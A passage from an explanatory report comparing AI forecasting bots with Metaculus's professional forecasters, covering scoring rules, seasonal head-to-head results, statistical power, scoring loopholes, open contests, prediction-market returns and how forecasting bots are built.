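Metaculus also forms a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. If it picked them by their results on the shared questions, which both bots and Pros answered, the team would include bots that had been lucky on the same questions used for the comparison. In spring 2026, only six of the ten team members were also among the ten best bots on the shared questions. A bot called cassi, presumably from the company that leads ForecastBench, ranked fourth among the bots on the shared questions but had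 not qualified for the team. Metaculus compares its method to a qualifying tournament and points out that it also chose the Pros on their past results.

Metaculus combines a team's forecasts on a yes/no question by taking the median. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the median for each option and scales the results to add up to 100%. For numeric questions, it averages the distributions. If a member misses a question, Metaculus computes the team's forecast from the other members' forecasts.

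### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

Metaculus ranks individual forecasters by their peer scores, which measure how much better someone did than everyone else on the same question. For a yes/no question at a single moment, the score is

peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln q)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the average runs over the probabilities q that all the other forecasters gave to it. Suppose three bots give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happens. Their peer scores are +49, +6 and −55, which add up to zero, as peer scores on a question always do. A hard question lowers everybody's log score but doesn't lower the average peer score, so no separate adjustment for difficulty is necessary.

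The main Metaculus site averages the peer score over the whole time a question is open. The tournaments use the spot peer score, which counts only the forecasts standing when the question closes.

Bots are ranked by total score, not average. In spring 2026, two bots had averages high enough for the top five but finished 41st and 21st because they had answered only 51 and 137 questions. Their averages may have reflected skill or luck, and ranking by total gives developers a reason to have their bots answer enough questions to tell which. The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 over 288 questions. That score can't be compared directly with the crowd forecast's average of 14.8 on the main site, because the two had different opponents.

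For the comparison of the two teams, Metaculus uses the head-to-head score, which is a spot peer score with only two participants:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened ÷ Pros' probability of what happened)

A negative score means that the Pros did better. Suppose the bot team says 70% and the Pro team says 80%.

| Outcome | Bots' probability of it | Pros' probability of it | Head-to-head score |
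|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.70 | 0.80 | −13.4 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.20 | +40.5 |

The more confident team wins a little if it is right and loses a lot if it is wrong. If the event really has an 80% chance, the bots lose 2.6 points on average, and if it has a 70% chance, they gain 2.8. The two teams break even at just over 75%.

The same example shows how large the gaps between the teams' scores were. If the true chance is 80% and the Pros forecast 80%, bots that forecast 50% lose about 19 points on average, close to the gap in the second quarter of 2025. Bots that forecast 73% lose about 1.3 points, close to the gap in spring 2026.

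### Six seasons

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Autumn 2025 | no comparison published | |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

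The first five intervals come from Metaculus. The summer 2026 interval was calculated from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reported on December 1, 2026.

In the first year the bots showed no sign of catching up with the professional forecasters, which surprised Metaculus. The intervals are so wide that a constant score of −15 would fit all four results. There was some evidence, though, that the bots were improving. Metaculus kept a simple GPT-4o bot running, and it finished 4th of 55 in the first season, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. If its ability stayed about the same, the other bots must have been getting better. Metaculus warns that this is a rough control, because it changed the bot's prompt and news source and OpenAI changed the model slightly. A similar bot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a much more erratic record.

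If the bots were improving, a change in question types may partly explain why their gap to the Pros didn't shrink. The 2024 tournaments had only yes/no questions. In 2025 Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions, and the bots did worse on them. This accounts for about half of the apparent decline. The bot team's score fell from about −10 in 2024 to −20 in the second quarter of 2025, but it was −14.8 on that quarter's yes/no questions alone.

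The Pros may also have improved. They had practised as a team for a year and had better AI tools to speed up their research. The Pros whom Metaculus asked said learning to work together and borrowing each other's methods had helped more than the AI. The human standard in this series therefore isn't fixed, and it reflects the work of people who had AI tools.

Metaculus held a bot tournament in autumn 2025, and 39 participating developers answered its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*. Pros probably didn't take part, though Metaculus doesn't appear to have said why. Metaculus' list of its analyses, which runs to May 2026, contains no comparison with Pros for that season. Metaculus also describes the spring 2026 tournament as the fifth in the series, which is correct only if autumn isn't counted. Nearly all of the bots' measured progress happened between June 2025 and January 2026, and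 without an autumn comparison, these results don't show whether it was gradual or sudden.

The bot team's score rose by almost 19 points from the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026, about four standard errors, so the improvement is hard to attribute to chance. The time limits had also changed in the Pros' favour. Pros had three days per question instead of two, while bots had an hour and a half instead of two hours.

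From spring to summer 2026 the score rose by another point, but Wilson found the change well within the range of chance (p = 0.784). The p-values Metaculus published, 0.247 for spring and 0.935 for summer, exaggerate how much closer the summer result was, because the spring value is one-sided and the summer value is two-sided. The two-sided value for spring is about 0.49.

### Pros and bots as individuals

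Metaculus also ranks individual Pros and bots on the shared questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten Pros took the first ten places. In spring 2026, they took the first nine, and the bots GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas finished just ahead of the tenth Pro. In summer 2026, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

| Season | Pros in the top ten | Pros ahead of every bot |
|---|---|---|
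| April to June 2025 | 10 | 10 |
| Spring 2026 | 9 | 9 |
| Summer 2026 | 6 | 4 |

The Pros look stronger in the individual rankings than in the team scores. In spring 2026 the two teams were statistically indistinguishable, yet nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. One reason is that each Pro can see nine colleagues' forecasts and read their comments before a question closes, so her own forecast already has much of the benefit of a team. Bots can't see each other's forecasts, and get that benefit only when Metaculus combines their forecasts afterwards. GreeneiBot2 would presumably have compared better that spring with a Pro who couldn't consult anyone.

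The differences between individuals are also small. GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.49 and the Pro just above it averaged 20.57. The bot missed five of the 99 questions and the Pro missed one, and a missed question adds nothing to the total. Another bot, Preseen-Chestnut, would have placed fifth in a ranking by averages, with 23.16, but it answered only 71 of the questions and its interval ran from 11 to 35. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous than the individual ranking, because comparing more individuals makes it more likely that luck puts somebody in the wrong place.

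This caution applies to the summer ranking too. The number of Pros in the top ten fell from nine to six, which may reflect rapid progress by the bots. But the field also grew from 173 bots to 274, and the team score hardly changed over the same period.

### Results by type of question

| Type of question | April to June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 (55 questions) | −2.51 (63 questions) |
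| Numeric | −23.2 (21 questions) | +3.47 (21 questions) |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 (17 questions) | −5.02 (9 questions) |

The figures are the bot team's average head-to-head scores. The spring tournament had 27 numeric questions with Pro forecasts, but the +3.47 seems to cover only the 21 with continuous answers, such as prices. The bots must have scored about +1 on the other six for the overall score to be −1.25.

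Metaculus advises readers not to put much weight on these comparisons, because the samples are small. It gives no confidence intervals for the numeric questions, whose scores failed a test for the normal distribution that the usual calculation assumes. The safest conclusion is that the bots did much better in 2026 on all three question types. It is still unclear whether they are now better than the Pros on numeric questions and worse on multiple choice.

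The more favourable mix of questions explains only about 1.3 of the 19 points by which the bots improved. Multiple choice, their worst type, fell from 17 of 93 shared questions to 9 of 99. If the bots had scored the same on each type as in 2025, their overall score on the spring mix would have been about −18.7 instead of −20.0.

Better programming, rather than better judgement about the future, may explain some of the bots' large gains on numeric and multiple-choice questions. In the second quarter of 2025, three of the ten members of the bot team were Metaculus's own bots, and their prompt left out the upper and lower bounds of numeric questions. Many bots also shared code that misread multiple-choice answers, which forced Metaculus to relaunch eight questions. Metaculus disclosed both problems at the time. It later improved how its prompt handled the bounds, and in spring 2026 none of its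 own bots were in the team. This explanation applies less to the yes/no questions, on which the bots still gained 12 points.

### What a hundred questions can establish

Head-to-head scores vary widely from one question to the next. In the example above, where the bots forecast 70% and the Pros correctly forecast 80%, the Pros' average advantage is 2.6 points, but the bots' score on any single question is either −13.4 or +40.5. Extreme forecasts can produce even larger swings. If the Pros forecast 99%, the bots forecast 90% and the answer is no, the bots gain 230 points. Over 99 questions, this one result would raise the bots' average by 2.3 points, nearly twice the Pros' lead in spring 2026.

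The published interval shows how variable the spring scores were. It extends 3.62 points on either side of the average. For 99 questions, that distance should be about 1.98 standard errors, and the standard error is the standard deviation s divided by √99. This gives

s = 3.62 × √99 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 18 points

A standard formula then gives the number of questions a tournament needs to detect a true gap of d points:

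n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ d)²

A result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the usual 5% level. Adding 0.84, for a total of 2.8, gives the tournament an 80% chance of reaching that level if the gap is real. If the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points, then n = (2.8 × 18.15 ÷ 1.25)², or roughly 1,650 questions.

The spring tournament could reliably detect leads of about 5 points or more. With 99 questions, the chance of detecting a true lead of 1.25 points is only about one in ten. Detecting a lead that small reliably would take more than five years at about 100 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, and the bots at the end would have little in common with those at the start. If the true gap is the 0.26 points of summer 2026 and scores vary as they did in spring, it would take about 38,000 questions.

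This is why Metaculus warns against treating the spring result as a tie. But the interval excluded a Pro lead of more than about 5 points. The bots would lose by 5 points on average if they forecast about 66% when the Pros forecast 80% and the true chance was 80%. So any Pro lead in spring was smaller than in this example, and much smaller than in 2025.

Across the two 2026 seasons combined, with more weight on the more precise one, the Pros led by 1.0 points. The 95% interval runs from a Pro lead of 4.1 points to a bot lead of 2.1. The summer average is closer to zero than spring's, but it has little effect on the combined result because its interval is much wider.

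The Pros also outscored the bots on 64% of the shared questions in spring. If each team had been equally likely to do better on any given question, the probability of a majority that large would have been less than 1%. The average lead was still small because the bots' wins were often larger than the Pros', as one would expect if the Pros were more confident. In the example with 70% and 80%, the Pros win whenever the event happens. If its true chance is 70%, they win 70% of the time but still lose on average. The count of wins therefore doesn't show that the Pros were more accurate, though it does suggest that the two teams forecast differently.

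They had become more alike, however. The same calculation for the second quarter of 2025 gives a standard deviation of about 42 points, compared with 18 in spring 2026. The most likely reason is that the two teams' forecasts had moved closer together, since two teams that give similar probabilities can't win or lose much against each other. The bots may simply have learned to forecast well, or the Pros may now rely on the same models for research as the bots do. It isn't possible to tell from the scores how much each explanation contributed.

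Like the ForecastBench figures, these intervals don't account for any correlation between questions. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight when it ranks the bots, but every question in the Pro comparison has full weight.

### Loopholes and limits

One loophole concerns numeric questions whose answers have to be whole numbers, such as how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. Metaculus originally launched some of these questions as if any value were possible, including 60.5 aircraft. Some developers noticed and programmed their bots to put all the probability on whole numbers. Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution" because of its many spikes.

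For example, suppose the scoring system divides the range into cells, two for every whole number. Two forecasters both think there is a 10% chance of exactly 60 deliveries. One spreads the 10% evenly over two cells, and the other puts all of it in the cell that contains 60. If Airbus delivers 60, the second forecaster gets a head-to-head score of 100 × ln 2, or +69, even though both held the same belief. If a whole team did this on one question in 99, its average would rise by 0.7 points. The bot team's forecast is an average of ten distributions, so a spike in one of them would have a smaller effect.

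People can't easily do the same, because they have to draw their distributions by clicking on a screen, while bots submit theirs as a list of numbers. Metaculus now converts such questions to a discrete type when it discovers them. The Airbus question now has 152 possible outcomes, one for each whole number from 0 to 150 and one for anything higher, so putting probability on whole numbers no longer gives any advantage. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and with a gap of about one point between the teams, a few missed questions could affect the result.

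Metaculus also rejects any forecast on a numeric question that puts almost no probability inside the question's range, because a single such forecast could receive an extremely negative score. The website doesn't let people enter these forecasts either, but only bots seem to run into the rule, especially those on weaker models. A bot whose forecast is rejected misses the question instead of losing hundreds of points, and the bot team's forecast for that question comes from the other members. The scores therefore leave out some of the bots' worst mistakes, which are probably the ones that matter most to anyone who wants to use a bot outside a tournament.

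Having an hour and a half when the Pros have three days probably doesn't handicap the bots much, because a program can run many searches at once and doesn't get tired. The Pros have to fit their questions around sleep and other work. Metaculus has only changed the two time limits together, and along with many other things, so its results can't show how much an extra day helps the Pros or an extra hour helps a bot.

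Metaculus's method of choosing the bot team also has a weakness. The qualifying ranking excludes the shared questions, but it uses questions from the same months. If surprising news affects both sets, a bot with a lucky bias can qualify because of that bias and then benefit from it again in the comparison. Paleka and colleagues' example of coins that all depend on one hidden toss illustrates the same problem. The Pros, by contrast, earned their places in earlier years. Metaculus reduces the problem by giving related questions less weight in the qualifying ranking. Choosing the team on the previous season's results would remove it, but many bots change their models between seasons, so last season's ten best may no longer be the best.

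Finally, the tournaments, like other live contests, only test short-range forecasts. The spring questions resolved between January and May 2026, so even the earliest forecasts looked only a few months ahead. Over such a period a forecaster can often do well by assuming that little will change, and two thirds of the spring yes/no questions resolved to no. The tournaments provide no evidence on how bots and Pros would compare on questions about the next two or five years, when more can change and forecasters have less news to go on.

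### Metaculus's own forecast

When it launched FutureEval in February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could surpass its community forecast by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. Its chief executive, Deger Turan, said that models were not yet better than the Pros but were improving fast enough that people should prepare for that to change. In the spring tournament, which was already under way, the bot team finished within 1.25 points of the Pros. Metaculus didn't publish those results until September, so for most of 2026 the latest available comparison was from the second quarter of 2025.

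The projection comes from a different part of FutureEval, a leaderboard on which Metaculus runs the major models with one standard prompt, recent news and five forecasts per question. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains the calculation. In May 2026 the best model on the leaderboard was about 16 peer score points behind the Pros, roughly the difference between GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and GPT-5.1, released 18 months later in November 2025. Another 18 months of progress at the same rate would close the gap around May 2027, close to the June 2027 date in the review. This method extends past scores in a straight line, and the review calls it naive.

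The first date seems to have been slightly early. In mid-May 2026, a month after models were projected to pass the community, the review described them as near the community's accuracy but not ahead of it. Such projections are so uncertain that missing by a month or two would be a good result.

Whether the second date was too late depends on what counts as an AI system. The ten-bot team was statistically indistinguishable from the Pros in spring 2026, more than a year before the projected date. But the projection was about single models with a standard prompt, and most of the team's members were more elaborate systems that outside developers had built around such models. The simple bots were still well behind, and none of Metaculus's own bots made the top 20 of the combined spring ranking, which included all ten Pros. The Forecasting Research Institute also based its July parity announcement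 on elaborate systems. So although the best bots, working as a team, have come within a point or so of the Pros, Metaculus's date for single models could still prove about right.

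## Open contests, prediction markets and other live tests

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The Cup is the most popular tournament for people on Metaculus, and bots may enter but can't win prizes. Unlike the bot tournaments, it lets anyone join, and forecasters can change their forecasts while a question is open and see the crowd forecast for much of that time.

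### What a rank in the Cup measures

A season lasts about four months and has around fifty questions. In summer 2026, entrants had to forecast the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction. Another question was whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius.

In the bot tournaments, only the forecast standing at the close counts. Metaculus bases the Cup's forecasting prize on time-averaged scores, so how long a forecaster held a good forecast also matters. Suppose a question is open for 40 days. Fay answers on the first day and stays 20 points better than the other entrants, so she scores 20. Gus answers halfway through and is 30 points better from then on, but he scores only 15 because he earned nothing for the first 20 days.

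Slow updates also lower a forecaster's score. Suppose news on day 30 moves everyone else from 50% to 95%, but Hal is on holiday and stays at 50% for two more days. If the event happens, he is 64 points behind the others during those two days, which lowers his average for the question by 3.2 points. If this happens on ten questions, he loses 32 points without making any bad judgements.

A program that checks the news every hour rarely has this problem. Telling the Future, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes the company's bot reading election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government PDFs for one question and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. Few people would do that much research for a share of $5,000. Metaculus also gives larger shares of its tournament prizes to people who forecast more, as well as more accurately, so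 a brilliant forecaster who joins in the second month or skips half the questions will probably finish behind a good one who answers every question from the start.

The crowd forecast is hidden when a question opens. In the Cup's predecessor in early 2025, the Quarterly Cup, it stayed hidden for three to seven days. Metaculus copied 27 of that contest's 42 questions into its bot tournament and closed them there before the crowd forecast appeared, so that bots couldn't copy it. In the Cup itself, entrants can copy the forecast once it appears. In a discussion of its scoring rules, Metaculus agreed that constant copying would earn a high accuracy score, although the hidden periods help limit this. As one remedy, it considered ranking people only by their last forecast before the crowd's appeared.

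An entrant that copies the crowd's forecast will probably beat most of the field but is unlikely to win, because it never does better than the crowd. To win, it has to disagree with the crowd and be right. In CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), Mantic's chief executive, Toby Shevlane, says his company's system did this in the summer Cup. Early on, it gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, when the consensus was roughly 30%. He won, so Mantic was about 29 points ahead of the consensus for as long as both forecasts stood. If he had lost, it would have been 15 points behind. Shevlane chose the example after the result was known, so it is hardly evidence that Mantic regularly beats the crowd.

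### From fourth place to first

Mantic came fourth in the autumn 2025 Cup, which ended in January 2026, the highest place an AI system had reached. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. During the summer Cup, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning.

Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning bot and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. According to CNA, Mantic finished ahead of every person and every bot except one called laertes, so laertes must be Liang's. FutureSearch appears to have been the AI system in fifth place. Preseen missed the top five.

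Metaculus also enters its own simple bots in the Cup, and their results show how misleading a rank among all entrants can be.

| Cup | Model behind the Metaculus bot | Rank among all entrants | Rank among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

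In spring 2026 the bot was in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of those who answered most of the questions. Of the nearly 1,100 people it beat, only about 20 had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Its rank is the same in both columns because everyone who beat it had also answered most of the questions. A Cup therefore has about fifty serious competitors, however many people enter.

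It's easier to come first by luck in a field of fifty than in a field of a thousand. Checking whether the same people do well again helps show how much luck matters. Of the 16 best forecasters in the Quarterly Cup for the third quarter of 2024, ten were in the top 16 again in the fourth, according to Metaculus (2024). If there were about fifty serious entrants and their order was random, about five would have repeated. So good results do persist, though part of the reason is probably diligence rather than judgement.

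The order near the top is less stable. Partway through the summer 2026 Cup, only two people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, along with the bots from Mantic and Liang. Preseen's bot had dropped from third to about 40th. Mantic's run of fourth place, a top-ten finish and second place is therefore better evidence of skill than any single win, and Liang's bot has now done well twice. The next Cup, scheduled from August 28, 2026 to January 1, 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), will test whether both bots can repeat these results.

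The people in the Cup are also not necessarily the best in the world, so a bot's win there doesn't contradict Wilson's report that the Pros had a small, statistically insignificant lead over the bot team that summer. A bot can win an open contest partly by monitoring the questions constantly, which helps much less when both sides are scored on one forecast at a fixed time.

Bots have also done well in a larger contest that Metaculus runs with Astral Codex Ten, with questions about a whole year. In the 2025 edition, GreeneiBot2, the winner of the spring 2026 bot tournament, came ninth of 2,975 entrants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026). Metac-o1+asknews, judging by its name one of Metaculus's simple bots, came 11th, much higher than the simple bots placed in the Cups. The thread doesn't list how many questions the other entrants answered, so some of the difference may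 again come from casual entrants.

### What trading profits show

On a prediction market, forecasters bet money when they disagree with the crowd. A contract on Kalshi or Polymarket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents corresponds to a 40% chance. Someone who correctly believes the chance is 50% can buy at 40 cents and make 10 cents per contract on average.

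Hürriyet Daily News reports that Theo Summer, a founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. Hindustan Times puts the total at $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Scott Alexander heard a similar story from Summer, and a founder of another company told him that it was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both founders, though he notes that they may have been lucky. Both companies sell forecasts, so they benefit from publicity about their profits.

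Even if the figures are right, a trader's profit depends on how much she bets as well as on how well she forecasts. Suppose she has $1,000, the price is 40 cents and the true chance is 50%. If she stakes a sixth of her money each time, one win and one loss leave her with $1,042. If she stakes half each time, they leave her with $875. Her forecasts are equally good, but with the larger bets she will almost certainly lose nearly all her money in the long run.

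The stake that makes money grow fastest over many bets is a share (p − m)/(1 − m) of the trader's funds, where p is the true chance and m is the price. This is known as the Kelly criterion. Her average growth per bet, on a logarithmic scale, is then

p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

This equals her expected log score minus the market's. Multiplied by 100, it is the average head-to-head score she would get against the price. So profit and forecasting score measure the same thing for a trader who sizes her bets this way and pays no fees. In the example, she gains about 2% per bet, or about 2 head-to-head points.

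At that rate, turning $35 into $1.94 million takes about 535 bets, or two or three a day for seven months, if she reinvests everything. An ordinary forecasting advantage can therefore produce a vast return over enough bets. An AI has the edge here because it can bet on hundreds of markets a week. As Alexander points out, a person may need hours to find a mispriced market and more hours to work out what to bet, and can then put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects.

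Traders can also choose their questions. Contest entrants do best by answering nearly everything, but a trader can ignore a thousand sensible prices and bet on the ten that are clearly wrong. A profit shows that the trader found some wrong prices, but it is weak evidence of how the trader's forecasts would compare with the market's on a random sample. A program can also make money through speed alone, without predicting anything, if it reads an official announcement a minute before other traders do.

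Fees have the opposite effect. If the exchange charges two cents per contract, then on average the trader with a 10-cent advantage still makes eight cents per contract, but someone whose forecasts are only one cent better than the price loses one cent. A trader who only breaks even may therefore be slightly more accurate than the market's prices.

Survivorship bias is another concern, because newspapers don't report on traders who lost their $35. If prices were fair and nobody had any skill, no betting strategy could give more than a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million, because traders would only break even on average. Millions of Americans use Kalshi and Polymarket. If enough of them kept staking everything they had, a few would make such fortunes by luck and appear in a list of Kalshi's best returns. Most people don't gamble like that, and this trader runs a forecasting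 company, so skill is the more likely explanation. But the reports don't give the number or size of his bets, which we would need to know to be confident.

FutureSearch's AI had a more modest result, a 6% gain between June and September on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. A single winning $4,000 bet at 40 cents would make the same $6,000. A gain spread over several hundred small bets would be much stronger evidence of skill, but the report doesn't give the number of bets.

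The easy profits may not last, either. When Alexander asked Summer whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, Summer said no. His AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi, and other people's AIs were starting to compete for the rest. Summer's co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon. If they do, prices will become more accurate and harder to beat, so a system's profits could fall even as its forecasts improve.

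AI systems may do best at forecasting financial markets. Metaculus has a separate finance contest, Market Pulse, in which forecasters must keep updating their forecasts. Bots can win prizes there, unlike in the Cup (Metaculus, 2026). Preseen's bot beat all the people in a recent edition. Before the summer Cup ended, Alexander's best guess was that bots were very slightly better than the top human forecasters at finance and very slightly worse at everything else. The Cup's result is weak evidence against the second half of that guess, because luck and attention can affect a rank so much.

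### FutureX and Prophet Arena

FutureX is a live benchmark for AI agents, which are programs that can search the web and take several steps before they answer. It requires a different kind of answer from the Metaculus contests. For example, one question in *Futurex Online*, a set of its questions that closed between August 19 and 25, 2026, was how much revenue the electronics company Keysight would report for its third fiscal quarter. The instructions require only the exact published figure, in millions of dollars.

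On FutureX's questions of this kind, an agent that expects revenue to fall within a range can't say so in its answer, though it could on Metaculus's numeric questions. Success on these FutureX questions is therefore better evidence of skill at finding and extrapolating figures than of calibration.

The questions have four levels, and the Keysight question is at level 4. Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice* lists scores for agents built on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Higher scores are better.

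| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milkyway | 71.43 | 82.26 | 63.05 | 45.85 | 60.9 |
| MiroFlow | 64.29 | 72.82 | 59.45 | 46.8 | 57.5 |
| Flash-Searcher | 62.81 | 60.56 | 45.61 | 33.17 | 45.34 |

The overall scores match a weighted average of the four levels (10%, 20%, 30% and 40%), so they depend mostly on levels 3 and 4. Milkyway and Flash-Searcher use the same underlying model, so the gap of more than 15 points between them presumably comes from the programs around it.

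The smaller gaps may mean very little. If level 1 scores are percentages of correct answers, 71.43 and 64.29 match 10 and 9 correct answers out of 14, so Milkyway's lead over MiroFlow on that level could be a single question. The table also covers only one week and compares the agents only with each other, not with human forecasters or market prices, so it can't show whether any of them forecasts better than people.

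Foresight-32B, a model from the ForecastBench entrant Lightning Rod, reached first place in a separate sports ranking on Prophet Arena, another live benchmark. Lightning Rod had trained the model on past questions, so the result is some evidence that skill learned from backtests carries over to events that haven't happened yet. But first place among models on sports doesn't show that Foresight-32B can beat the betting odds, or that it would do as well on elections and wars.

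## How the competing systems produce a forecast

Most contest entrants use an existing language model from a company such as OpenAI or Google and write a scaffold, the program that searches for news, prompts the model and combines its answers. Danny Halawi's team built an early example in 2024. Their system gave models news articles from web searches, and they trained a model on written reasoning that had led to better Brier scores than the crowd's. Today's systems still search, reason and combine answers, but they search more thoroughly and use much better models.

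### One question, step by step

A typical system begins with the question's resolution criteria. In early 2026, for example, bots in the Metaculus tournament had to forecast whether OpenAI would file to list its shares on the stock market before March 15. American companies often send regulators a confidential draft before they file publicly, so a bot had to check whether a draft would count. Bot makers told Metaculus that misread criteria had caused catastrophic misses. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, bots also sometimes mistake an open question for one that has already resolved, and submit a forecast close to 0% or 100%.

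The system then breaks the question into smaller ones, such as whether OpenAI has hired banks, whether its executives have mentioned a date, and how long companies usually take to file after the first press reports. It turns these into search queries, reads the results, and throws out pages that are irrelevant or out of date.

Next the system estimates a base rate, which is how often similar events happen. Suppose one in ten companies that were reportedly preparing to list went on to file within two months. The system could start from 10% and adjust for what it has found about OpenAI.

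Metaculus's own bots use a prompt of about 30 lines to reason about the evidence. The model must write down how much time is left, what the answer would be if nothing changed, a scenario that leads to no, and a scenario that leads to yes. The prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The model has to end with a probability.

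A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so most systems run the prompt several times. Metaculus's bots run it five times. If the answers are 4%, 6%, 6%, 9% and 20%, the mean is 9% but the median is 6%, because the median doesn't depend on how far the outlier is from the other answers.

Some systems then adjust the result with a formula fitted to their past forecasts. The usual one is Platt scaling:

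ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original forecast and p′ the adjusted one. If past forecasts were underconfident, a is greater than 1 and moves forecasts away from 50%. With a = 1.2 and b = 0, a forecast of 6% becomes 3.6%. If past forecasts were overconfident, a is less than 1 and moves forecasts towards 50%. With a = 0.8 and b = 0, 6% becomes 10%. The constant b corrects a general lean towards yes or no, like the one Schoenegger's team found in their silicon crowd.

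Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions from the first half of 2025. In a backtest by Phan and colleagues on 177 questions, it improved the system's score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. That adjustment alone put the system ahead of the human crowd, which scored 0.0952 without Platt scaling. Newer models may need the adjustment less. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found no clear overall gain from it for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

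A cruder adjustment is to cap forecasts, for example at 3% and 97%. Under Metaculus's logarithmic scoring, a bot that forecasts 99.9% instead of 97% scores about 3 points more if the event happens and 340 fewer if it doesn't. The more extreme forecast raises its expected score only if the bot is wrong less than about once in 116 times. A bot that occasionally misreads a question will probably do better with a cap.

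### What the leading entrants disclose

Cassi, the company that led ForecastBench in 2026, follows these steps fairly closely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Cassi's system writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current information, and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another reads their reasoning and produces the final probability. Between January and July, Cassi improved how the system gathers and organises information but kept the overall design.

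According to an overview published by its maker, GreeneiBot2, the winning bot of spring 2026, runs several kinds of research in parallel, using the news service AskNews, the search company Perplexity and GPT-5's own web search. It also takes screenshots of the pages that will settle a question and has a model read them. For numeric questions it builds a full probability distribution, and it combines several runs before submitting. Metaculus repeats this description but says it doesn't show why the bot won.

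Telling the Future reports that agents still can't read some web pages that people can, especially pages that rely on JavaScript, so the screenshots may matter more than they seem to. A bot that can't open the official page may have to depend on an out-of-date news article.

Companies keep other parts secret or pay for data that hobbyists can't get. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Mantic gives its system paywalled datasets, and that Preseen is trying to score pundits' track records to decide whose opinions to use. Torchcast told the Institute only that it has several agents and a mix of its own and commercial models.

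*Agentic Forecasting* describes an agent called BLF that revises its forecast as it researches. After each search, it updates a set of notes with its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions it still has to answer. It uses these questions to choose the next search, and submits a forecast after at most ten steps.

### What controlled comparisons show

Winning systems differ in so many ways that their results can't show which parts helped. To find that out, somebody has to change one part and keep the rest the same. Metaculus does this in live tests of its own bots, which all use the same prompt.

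The clearest result from spring 2026 is that models forecast better when they reasoned for longer. Metaculus ran a standard version and a longer-reasoning version of each of eight models, and the longer-reasoning version did better in all eight pairs. If reasoning effort made no difference, the probability of a result this one-sided in its favor would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.004. The pairs answered the same questions, so they aren't fully independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than this probability implies.

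| Model | Standard | Higher reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.56 | 11.32 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.20 | 8.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.47 | 8.62 |

These are average peer scores against Metaculus's other bots, so higher is better. The size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. GPT-5.1 gained three times as much as GPT-5.2, a later model from the same company, but that difference is probably mostly noise.

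The choice of search provider made less difference. Metaculus gave eleven bots the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and varied how they searched. Perplexity came first with 3.47 points per question and AskNews second with 3.23, but Perplexity's interval ran from −2.04 to 8.99. Earlier seasons had different winners. Three setups looked worse than AskNews because their intervals didn't overlap with its own. The bot with no search also scored lower than AskNews, but their intervals overlapped, so the test was too noisy to show even that news helps.

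Other evidence strongly suggests that news matters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that removing search made the AIA Forecaster's Brier score 3.6 times worse in its live test. It also cites evidence from that system's backtest that an agent does better when it can search again after reading the first results.

*Agentic Forecasting* tested the running notes by backtesting the agent with and without them on 400 ForecastBench questions. The agent had the same search tools in both cases.

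| Model | Brier Index without notes | Change with notes |
|---|---|---|
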